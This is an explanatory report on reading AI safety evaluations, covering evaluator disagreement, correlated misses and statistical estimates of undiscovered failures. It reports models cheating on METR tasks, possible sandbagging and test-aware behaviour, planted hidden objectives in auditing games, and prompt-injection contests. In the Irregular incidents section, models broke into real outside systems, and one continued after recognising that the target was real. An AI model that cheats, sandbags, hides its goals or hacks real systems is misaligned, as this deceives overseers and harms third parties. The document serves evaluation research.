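A hypothetical task shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose that in six runs the model succeeds honestly twice, cheats three times and fails once. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 2 out of 6, or 33%. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate is 2 out of 3, or 67%. If cheating counts as success, it is 5 out of 6, or 83%. When this happens on many of the longest tasks, the fitted curve shifts a lot. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

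METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. The choice also affects comparisons between companies. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate would put it far ahead of both. Even without cheating, these numbers are approximate. One of the method's main authors warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate their precision.

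Sandbagging is harder to check because the evaluator has to infer why a model gave its answers. In Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both versions of one test and scored 99.6% on another. This is good evidence that it did not underperform there. But on the second test, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 52% of samples with an incentive to underperform and in none without one, so the text supplying the incentive seems to have revealed that it was a test. Doubt about whether a model recognized the test can weaken several evaluators' null results at once.

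Awareness rates are difficult to compare across models. Apollo, quoted by Forkast, cautioned that a lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model is less aware, or only that its awareness is less visible. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model in training, whose reasoning about tests had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was being tested.

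### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can make these adjustments only if the evaluator or developer publishes the details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, which they drew up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

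- how the test relates to a threat, and what result would show or rule out a dangerous capability
- the number and type of questions, and how graders marked them
- the model version, safeguards and elicitation methods
- average or maximum scores, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions
- how people performed on the same test, or another point of comparison
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed

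If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still get a full score.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, and the researchers chose them because they were comparatively detailed. At least one company fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, and no company met the other seven. None of the companies printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or said concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Reporting also varied within a single document,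 as OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another.

One of the gaps led to a misleading result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of SecureBio's virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, where they had to find every true statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier format had hidden.

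Google DeepMind reported no human scores, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini exceeded them on three of six tests. They acknowledge that the experts had taken a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did.

### Two evaluators on GPT-5.5 and biology

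SecureBio and US CAISI both tested GPT-5.5's biology skills before its release, and their conclusions seem to conflict. SecureBio found that the model beat all of its expert human scores on knowledge tests, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern. CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security. Details in OpenAI's card explain most of the disagreement.

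| Field | SecureBio | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Performance on knowledge tests, computer-based tasks and open-ended planning | Whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios |
| Version | Two pre-release checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | A checkpoint representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals |
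| Safeguards | Biology filters off; the model could still refuse | Reduced refusals in one version; filters not stated |
| Harness, budget and attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scoring | Test scores and experts' judgement of conversations | Not stated |
| Compared with | Human experts and leading AI models | A version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse |
| Validity checks | Corrected scores for refusals on one test | Not stated |

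The baseline each report uses matters most. One report could find that a model outperforms human experts and another that it is not much better than an earlier model, and both could be right if the earlier model also outperformed the experts.

CAISI's baseline also limits what its finding means for the public, because ordinary users had no access to the version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. Even if GPT-5.5 only matches that version in ability, it could give users more help than they had before, depending on how well its refusals and filters hold. SecureBio thought GPT-5.5 had stronger guardrails than OpenAI's previous leading model but did not test them systematically against jailbreaks.

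Differences in model versions and tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. To find out, SecureBio could run its own tests on the two models CAISI compared, with the same budget and treatment of refusals. If GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5, the difference in tasks would be the most likely explanation for CAISI's result.

### Which results are lower bounds

A capability score is a lower bound if the model earned it legitimately and might have done better with more help. UK AISI's network tests at 100 million tokens and its hacking challenges at 50 million tokens both produced lower bounds, because performance was still rising. Such a score can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but not that it is below one.

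Cheating may have inflated METR's figures of 71 and 270 hours for Sol, so they are not lower bounds. The 11.3-hour estimate is closer to being one, but its confidence interval extends down to 5 hours.

A score can understate a model's ability and still be useful for comparison. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons for hacking, and accepts that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take experts longest with the limit, and all six without it. The limit lets the institute track progress over time, though the newest models score so highly that the tasks barely distinguish between them.

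Comparing two models only at a small budget can make progress look slower than it is, even if both get the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. The researchers recommend testing both models at the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve of score against budget.

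The best comparisons usually come from one evaluator testing two models in the same way. METR re-evaluated older models when it changed its tasks and software, so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved 5, which is good evidence of improvement if both had the same harness and budget. Irregular's 26% average for GPT-5.5 can't be compared in this way with UK AISI's one success in ten, because the two results come from different attacks on different networks.

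## When agreement between evaluators counts as confirmation

Suppose two evaluators test a new model for a dangerous ability and neither finds it. If the model has the ability, each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it is 9% (30% of 30%) only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both used a harness too weak to bring out the ability, they would probably both miss it, and the second null result would add little evidence to the first.

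The full formula includes a term for the correlation between their mistakes:

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the evaluators' chances of missing the hazard, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one evaluator makes a miss by the other no more likely. When each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the hazard, the formula gives a 9% chance that both miss it if r is 0, 19.5% if r is 0.5, and 30% if r is 1, which is the same as for one evaluator alone.

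The correlation also affects how much a reader should change their mind. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. Suppose also that neither evaluator would report an ability that isn't there. One null result lowers the 20% to 7.0%. A second lowers it to 2.2% if the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, but only to 4.6% if r is 0.5.

Readers rarely know r, because measuring it requires a large set of hazards known to be present and a record of which ones each evaluator missed. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but research on software reliability gives good reason to expect r to be above zero.

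### Lessons from software reliability

In N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version and uses the majority answer. With three versions, it still gives the right answer if one fails, but not if two fail in the same way on the same input.

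In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program without working together, and each version went through a million automated tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that several versions failed on the same input much more often than expected by chance. The experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the one program they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

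Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model of how programmers who never spoke to one another could make errors that coincide. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so many programmers get the same ones wrong. The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Let θ be the chance that a typical evaluator misses a particular hazard, and let q be the average of θ over all hazards. The chance that two evaluators both miss a hazard is then

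P(both miss) = q² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between hazards. It can't be negative, so the rate of joint misses is at least as high as the simple product.

For example, suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of missing a given hazard in the easier half and a 55% chance of missing one in the harder half. The average miss rate is still 30%, but two evaluators would both miss a hazard 15.3% of the time, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Five evaluators would all miss it 2.5% of the time, about ten times the 0.24% expected under independence. Nearly all of these shared misses would involve the harder hazards.

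Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to cover teams that use different methods. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance, which measures whether the two methods have trouble with the same cases:

P(both miss) = q_A q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Suppose method A misses each hazard in the first half of a set 5% of the time and each in the second half 55% of the time, while method B does the reverse. Each method misses 30% on average, but both miss the same hazard only 2.75% of the time, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across the whole set. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats such a negative covariance between miss rates as unlikely in practice. Even so, a second evaluator whose blind spots only partly overlap with the first's is more useful than an equally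 good one with the same blind spots.

These models describe an average pair of teams. Popov and Strigini (1998) pointed out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that predicting how one specific pair will behave is a different problem. Someone with two reports on the same AI model has a specific pair, and has to look for reasons those two evaluators might have made the same mistake.

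### Common causes in AI testing

Shared tasks and tools are the easiest common cause of agreement to spot. OpenAI and SecureBio both scored GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's virology questions and got similar results. Their agreement makes an arithmetic error unlikely, but a wrong answer key would have affected both scores, as would questions that had leaked into the model's training data. Evaluators who use the same AI model to grade answers will share its grading errors.

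Evaluators of an unreleased model often also share restrictions on access. If the developer gives all of them a checkpoint that is weaker than the released model, they will all underestimate the released model. Short deadlines have a similar effect. Apollo had three days with Astra, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for its own evaluations. In that time, few evaluators would find a behaviour that takes weeks of probing to bring out, however many tried.

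A shared threat model leads evaluators to look for the same risks. If two biology teams both picture a novice asking questions in a chat window, neither will learn how much the AI model helps an expert who runs it as an agent for a month. Evaluators often choose threat models with developers. For instance, Irregular built one test around a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company, a risk both its staff and its partners had identified as important. This collaboration makes the test more relevant to developers, but it also means a developer and an outside evaluator can overlook the same threat.

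The most troublesome common cause is evaluation awareness, because it can affect evaluators who have nothing else in common. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, r will be close to 1 for any pair of tests it can recognise, and a third such test would add almost no evidence. To add more, a team would need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a method that relies less on the model's behaviour, such as examining its internal activity.

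### The Irregular incidents

Several developers can also depend on the same contractor. Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All four had used test environments from the contractor Irregular. On 18 September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

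| Developer | Disclosed | Test environment | Internet access | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Irregular | On by mistake | Broke into three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular | On by mistake | Broke into one website |
| OpenAI | 4 August | UK AISI | On deliberately | Used outside accounts and services without permission |
| Meta | 5 August | Irregular | On by mistake | Broke into one outside service |
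| Google | 18 September | Irregular | On by mistake | Broke into three companies' systems |

OpenAI disclosed the UK AISI case on the same day as its Irregular case, but the two had different causes. Irregular also had no part in OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion in July or in an incident during Frontier Security's tests of the Kimi model, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026).

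The test machines in Irregular's environment should have had no connection to the public internet, but they did. Anthropic and OpenAI both said their models were told there was no such connection. Irregular had also given a fictional target company a name without realising that it matched a real domain. Some models found the real site and attacked it as though it were part of the exercise, mostly using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

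Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents show a problem with managing a supplier, because all four came from one badly configured test environment. They would have been evidence about model capability if the four laboratories had lost control of their models independently. This is right about containment, since the four disclosures amount to one piece of evidence that test environments leak. They are also weak evidence of differences in hacking ability, because the real domain was poorly protected and Irregular says most frontier models could easily exploit it.

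However, breaches with a shared cause can still be separate incidents. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario and said the cases were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supports him, as it describes a different fictional scenario for each of the company's three incidents.

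The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The breaches are therefore several observations of model behaviour, although Anthropic warned that its own three were not a controlled comparison.

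The months before the disclosures are a clearer example of a shared oversight. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April and Google's were in May, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Both had assumed the environment was sealed. Anthropic discovered the problem by a different method, searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems.

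The problem was harder to catch because it was rare. Irregular put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and the incidents usually came after hundreds of turns. At that rate, two reviewers who each read 500 random transcripts would both miss the problem at least 90% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

### Several teams looking for a planted fault

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a fault by planting one in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. In a blind auditing game in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave four teams different access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. A reader who had seen only the fourth team's report would have thought the model was sound. Because the teams had different access, it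 is hard to say how much of the difference in their results came from skill. One game with four teams is also too small to estimate q or r reliably.

AuditBench is a larger successor, with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length, then submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

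With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did slightly worse, at 30.9%, when it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many long scenarios. But the two set-ups tended to miss different things, as their results on two of the behaviours show:

| Set-up | Missed deference to users | Missed the animal-welfare behaviour | Average miss rate |
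|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 47 of 64 runs | 4 of 64 runs | 40% |
| Chat with Petri summaries | 23 of 64 runs | 27 of 64 runs | 39% |

If repeated runs on the same behaviour fail independently, these figures imply that two runs with ordinary chat would both miss it 27% of the time. The two runs would both miss it 14.5% of the time if each used a different set-up. That is slightly less than the 15.6% from multiplying the set-ups' average miss rates, so the two set-ups have the small negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows for. Sheshadri and colleagues picked out these two behaviours because the contrast was strong, so the benefit across all 14 is probably smaller.

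AuditBench also contains models that are hard for nearly every method. The most successful tools had a second AI model write a wide range of prompts, and the best one raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was small for models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Several auditors could all fail on such a model even if they used different tools.

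*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another blind game, in which one team of auditors looked for sandbagging in ten models. The researchers acknowledge that having only one team made it difficult to judge each method independently, and that they could not repeat the game once the team knew the answers. They therefore could not estimate a detection rate. The game was more useful for showing how methods fail than for showing how much evidence a null result provides.

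### Replication and second methods

An evaluator can check another's result by replicating the test under the same conditions. Replication can reveal chance results, mistakes in running the test and reporting errors, but it can't reveal faults in the test's design, because the repeated test has the same faults. Testing the same claim by a different method can reveal them, although if the two results disagree, it may be hard to tell which one is wrong.

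Anthropic and OpenAI tried something close to this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters for the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A Claude-based agent held long simulated conversations with OpenAI's models and with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and another copy of Claude scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, while o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better.

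Anthropic then used a second agent, which made many short attempts to draw out bad behaviour and ran 50 times on each model. It again found OpenAI's models somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. Repeating the first set of conversations would probably have shown o3 ahead again, so it would not have exposed this weakness in the claim that o3 did better.

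The two methods still had a lot in common, since both used Claude as the investigator and the judge. Anthropic had also built the software for its main tests around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues thought these errors complicated the results on deception but did not substantially change those on misuse.

OpenAI's half had the opposite bias. One of its tests replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3 on it. OpenAI (2025) said this was to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. If both companies had used that grader, they could have agreed on a difference between the models that didn't exist.

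OpenAI concluded that Anthropic's results reinforced its own finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were the most robust. There is fairly good evidence for this in the case of o3, which was among the best models in OpenAI's scheming tests and did well in most of Anthropic's. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models in general, because Opus 4 did worse in OpenAI's scheming tests with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini, another reasoning model, did about as badly.

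The American and British government institutes have also tested models jointly, publishing results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 the following month. Each institute ran its own tests. A joint report confirms a finding only where both institutes tested the same claim. If one tested hacking and the other biology, the report covers more hazards, but each result still rests on one institute's work.

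A different method is of little use if it rarely detects anything. Suppose the first evaluator misses a hazard 30% of the time. Adding a second evaluator with unrelated mistakes but a 90% miss rate would lower the chance that both miss it only to 27%. Adding one with a 30% miss rate would lower that chance to 19.5%, even if the two evaluators' misses had a correlation of 0.5. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internal activity work differently from conversation, but they did worse than the best conversational tools. One of these internal tools, which is meant to steer the model towards honesty, lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

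## Estimating the failures that every team missed

When two teams have searched the same model, the overlap between their lists of failures gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Few probably remain if the lists are nearly the same, and many more if the lists have almost nothing in common. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces this method, called capture–recapture, to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

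Suppose one red team finds 20 kinds of failure and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 15 finds are also about 30% of the total, which must then be 50. As a formula:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of kinds of failure each team found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Together the teams know of 29 kinds (20 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 21 remain unseen.

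This formula tends to run high when the overlap is small. Chapman published a correction in 1951:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the two red teams, the estimated total is 47 kinds of failure, 18 of them unseen. Both figures are very uncertain. The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a standard error of about 10, so a 95% interval for the total runs from the 29 kinds already known to about 67. The teams may therefore have found every kind or missed more than half.

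### When the overlap misleads

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the basic formula: the population stays the same between searches, every member has the same chance of turning up, the searches are independent, and nobody makes mistakes matching the two lists. Red teaming can violate all four assumptions.

The estimate is too low when teams search the same easy places. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Two teams each find 60% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 16 in total. On average they have 7.4 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 35 instead of 100. Since the teams have found about 25 between them, a reader would think that about 10 failures were left when there were about 75. Teams tend to find the same easy failures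 and miss the same hard ones, and the extra overlap lowers the estimate, which makes the search look nearly complete.

Automated red teams may be especially prone to this. *AutoPI* (2026) describes several that settled on a few strategies for planting malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. When OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against a single defender, the attacks narrowed to a small class of strategies.

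When teams have different specialities, the formula overestimates the total instead. Suppose 50 of the 100 failures concern biology and 50 concern hacking. A biology team finds 40% of the biology failures and 10% of the hacking failures, while a security team does the reverse. Each team finds 25 failures, but on average only 4 are found by both, so the formula gives a total of 156. This matters for frontier models because developers usually choose evaluators for their different skills. Comparing SecureBio's list with Irregular's would provide almost no information about how many failures remain in either field.

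The two errors can also cancel out, and a reader who has only n₁, n₂ and m can't tell which is larger. With three or more lists, a statistician can at least check whether some pairs of teams overlap more than others.

The teams must also agree on what counts as one failure. If one team lists "gives hacking help when the user claims to be a teacher" and another lists "believes false claims about the user's job", it isn't obvious whether these are the same failure. In the example with 20 and 15 finds, a stricter reader who accepts only 3 of the 6 matches would double the estimate to 100, while a more generous reader who counts 10 matches would lower it to 30.

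Changes to the model cause another problem. If the developer fixes the failures the first team found before the second team starts, the two teams' findings will overlap little, even if few failures remain. The same can happen when two teams receive different checkpoints.

These estimates don't cover hazards that no team looked for. The formula works only if every failure has some chance of appearing on each list, so a total calculated from two sets of hacking tests includes only the kinds of hacking failures those tests can reveal.

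### What inspection and usability studies found

Software engineers have used capture–recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors, but few frontier models have that many outside teams testing for the same hazard.

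Engineers have also developed versions for cases where some defects are harder to find, or some inspectors are better. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which adapts the method to software testing by large groups of workers, cites a review of the versions in use. One of the most effective was a jackknife estimator that allows defects to differ in difficulty. In its simplest form, it adds most of the problems that only one team found to the number already known:

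N = S + f₁(k − 1) / k

S is the number of different problems found, f₁ is the number that only one team found, and k is the number of teams.

The best evidence on how much separate teams' findings overlap comes from usability testing, in which specialists look for features of a product that confuse its users. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped test sessions and detected 93 problems in total. All four found only 20% of these problems, and 46% were each found by just one evaluator. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems, with all four finding 41% of them, but 22% were still each found by just one evaluator.

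*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies. For each pair of evaluators, it measured agreement as the number of problems both reported divided by the number that at least one reported. Agreement ranged from 5% to 65% among evaluators who used the same method on the same system, and experienced evaluators also differed in what they found. In the red-team example, agreement would be 6 out of 29, or 21%.

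Rolf Molich, a usability consultant, ran a series of comparative studies with professional teams. In the first, four laboratories tested the same calendar program. According to Human Factors International, each reported between 4 and 98 problems, and the laboratory that reported 4 had run the most test sessions. Only one problem appeared in all four reports. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* puts the average agreement between two laboratories at 4%.

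Adding teams did not produce a common list of problems. In the second study, nine teams tested Hotmail, and no problem appeared in every report. Center Centre's *Learning from the Work of Others* reports that eight of the nine teams missed at least 75% of the problems that the group found. In the fourth study, 17 teams examined a hotel website, nine with usability tests and eight with expert reviews. A List Apart reports that they listed 340 problems, 205 of which each appeared in only one team's report. Only nine problems appeared in more than half of the reports.

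The jackknife formula gives an estimate of about 533 problems in total for the hotel website. If that is right, 17 professional teams working separately still missed more than a third of them.

Some of the disagreement was probably about judgement rather than detection. What counts as a usability problem is partly a matter of opinion, and false alarms make the lists longer without adding to the overlap, which raises the estimate. A successful jailbreak is easier to confirm, because another team can try to reproduce it. Different tasks and test users also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. When Molich later gave 35 professionals the same five videos of a car-rental website, they found more than 200 problems, but only a few were found by more than half the group.

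Matching problem descriptions is a weakness of this research too. Only one study in MeasuringU's review defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem. *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* warns that such matching "may be fundamentally unreliable". Still, the studies repeatedly found low overlap, so a second competent red team will probably find failures that the first one missed.

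### How likely the next failure is to be new

A single team's results can also give an estimate of what it has missed, if the team records how often it found each kind of failure. Suppose a team has 500 successful attacks and sorts them into kinds, and 40 of the attacks are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of these one-off cases divided by the size of the sample:

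P(next is new) = f₁ / n = 40 / 500 = 8%

If we set aside each of the 500 attacks in turn, in 40 cases the one set aside would be of a kind absent from the other 499. The next successful attack should therefore have about an 8% chance of being of a new kind.

The 8% applies to successful attempts, so if only 2% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is about 0.16%. We also can't infer from the estimate how many new kinds there are, because two fairly common kinds or a thousand very rare ones could make up the same 8%.

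A low Good–Turing estimate can mean that a team is stuck. If the team repeats one successful trick 490 times with small changes, one-off cases will be rare and the estimate will be close to zero. That is a fair forecast of what the team will find if it continues the same way, but real attackers may try something else.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI failures to give developers a rule for when they can stop testing. An ordinary Good–Turing bound is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so a developer who keeps checking it and stops when it looks low enough may stop too early. Li and colleagues devised an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it, with a chosen risk of error, such as 5%.

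The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 sessions in which people had used AI coding agents. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified failures, and the researchers grouped its descriptions into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random to simulate testing. At first, the chance that the next session would contain an unseen kind of failure was about 15%. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. Even after that much testing, a developer could expect to see a new kind of failure fairly often.

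Getting a reliable verdict on every session can be expensive. In one version of the method, a cheaper and less accurate labeller judges most sessions, and the developer pays for a reliable label on only some of them. In the experiment, where GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts were treated as correct, this version needed only 896 reliable labels on average, but the test was longer, with 8,943 sessions in total.

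The guarantee depends on the sample resembling real use, or differing from it in a known way. Red teams choose attacks that might work, and usually nobody knows how often ordinary users would make the same requests. The bound also ignores severity, so an unseen failure that deletes a company's database counts the same as one that leaves a typo in a comment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put a bound on the expected harm from extremely rare failures if the harm such a failure can cause has no upper limit.

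The estimate also depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide failures into kinds. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) lists three published classifications of language model errors that have roughly 8 to 20 categories each, far fewer than 538. With 20 broad categories, nearly every new failure would soon fall into a category already seen. Very narrow categories make more failures look new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate items raises the estimated chance of finding something new. Two evaluators' Good–Turing figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same categories.

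### What a test with no failures can rule out

If a team finds no failures at all, there is nothing to sort into kinds, but the number of trials still limits how common the failure can be. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

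A test of 300 trials without a failure gives weak assurance for a model with many users. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would happen about 100 times in 10 million uses, but 300 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. Bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Readers can pool null results from several teams if the trials were independent and drawn from the same kind of use. Five teams with 300 clean trials each would then have 1,500 between them, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.2%. Ten rewordings of one request are closer to one independent trial than to ten. Evaluation awareness would also make the trials dependent.

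A clean test result is almost worthless as evidence about the rarest harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much such a result should change a reader's mind by comparing a given rate of harmful answers with half that rate. Suppose none of 520 prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench, produces harm. The odds favouring a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were, but the odds favouring 0.1% over 0.05% fall only to 77% of what they were.

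Better attacks can make up for a small number of campaigns. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the same campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the odds only to two-thirds. A team's high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that its null results are informative. The reader also needs to know how often the team's methods succeed against safe models.

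### Public red-teaming contests

Contests could supply much better data for these estimates, because many people attack the same models under the same rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held on its online platform. Participants competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents produce malicious code, misinformation and other prohibited results.

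*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest in which participants hid instructions in material that agents would read. The researchers turned the results into a test set of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of bad behaviour. They removed duplicates and took at most nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. Some combinations had no successful attacks.

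Removing duplicates and capping the numbers makes a good test set, but it discards much of the information needed to estimate what the participants missed. Capture–recapture requires data on which participants found the same weakness, and Good–Turing requires data on which weaknesses were found only once. For combinations with no successful attacks, the rule of three would also require the number of independent attempts. UK AISI and US CAISI received the full contest data, so they may be able to calculate these estimates.

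Even with complete records, the estimate could be biased. Prizes encourage participants to concentrate on attacks that score points, and participants may copy one another. Both would increase the overlap between their findings and make the estimated total too low.

No one appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of a language model's failures based on the findings of separate red teams. The nearest example is in *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper that applied the method to two review tools. One tool found 12 defects and the other found none. Chapman's formula gives a total of 12, but this is not evidence that no defects remained, because a tool that finds nothing provides no information about how many the other one missed.

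Researchers have used Good–Turing and related estimators more often, but mostly for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems and diseases a language model could name but has not yet named. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a machine learning system will encounter conditions that its data barely covers. The work by Li and colleagues is the closest of these applications to what a reader of safety reports needs, but it covers one set of coding sessions and does not combine findings from separate teams.

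### Forecasting rare behaviours

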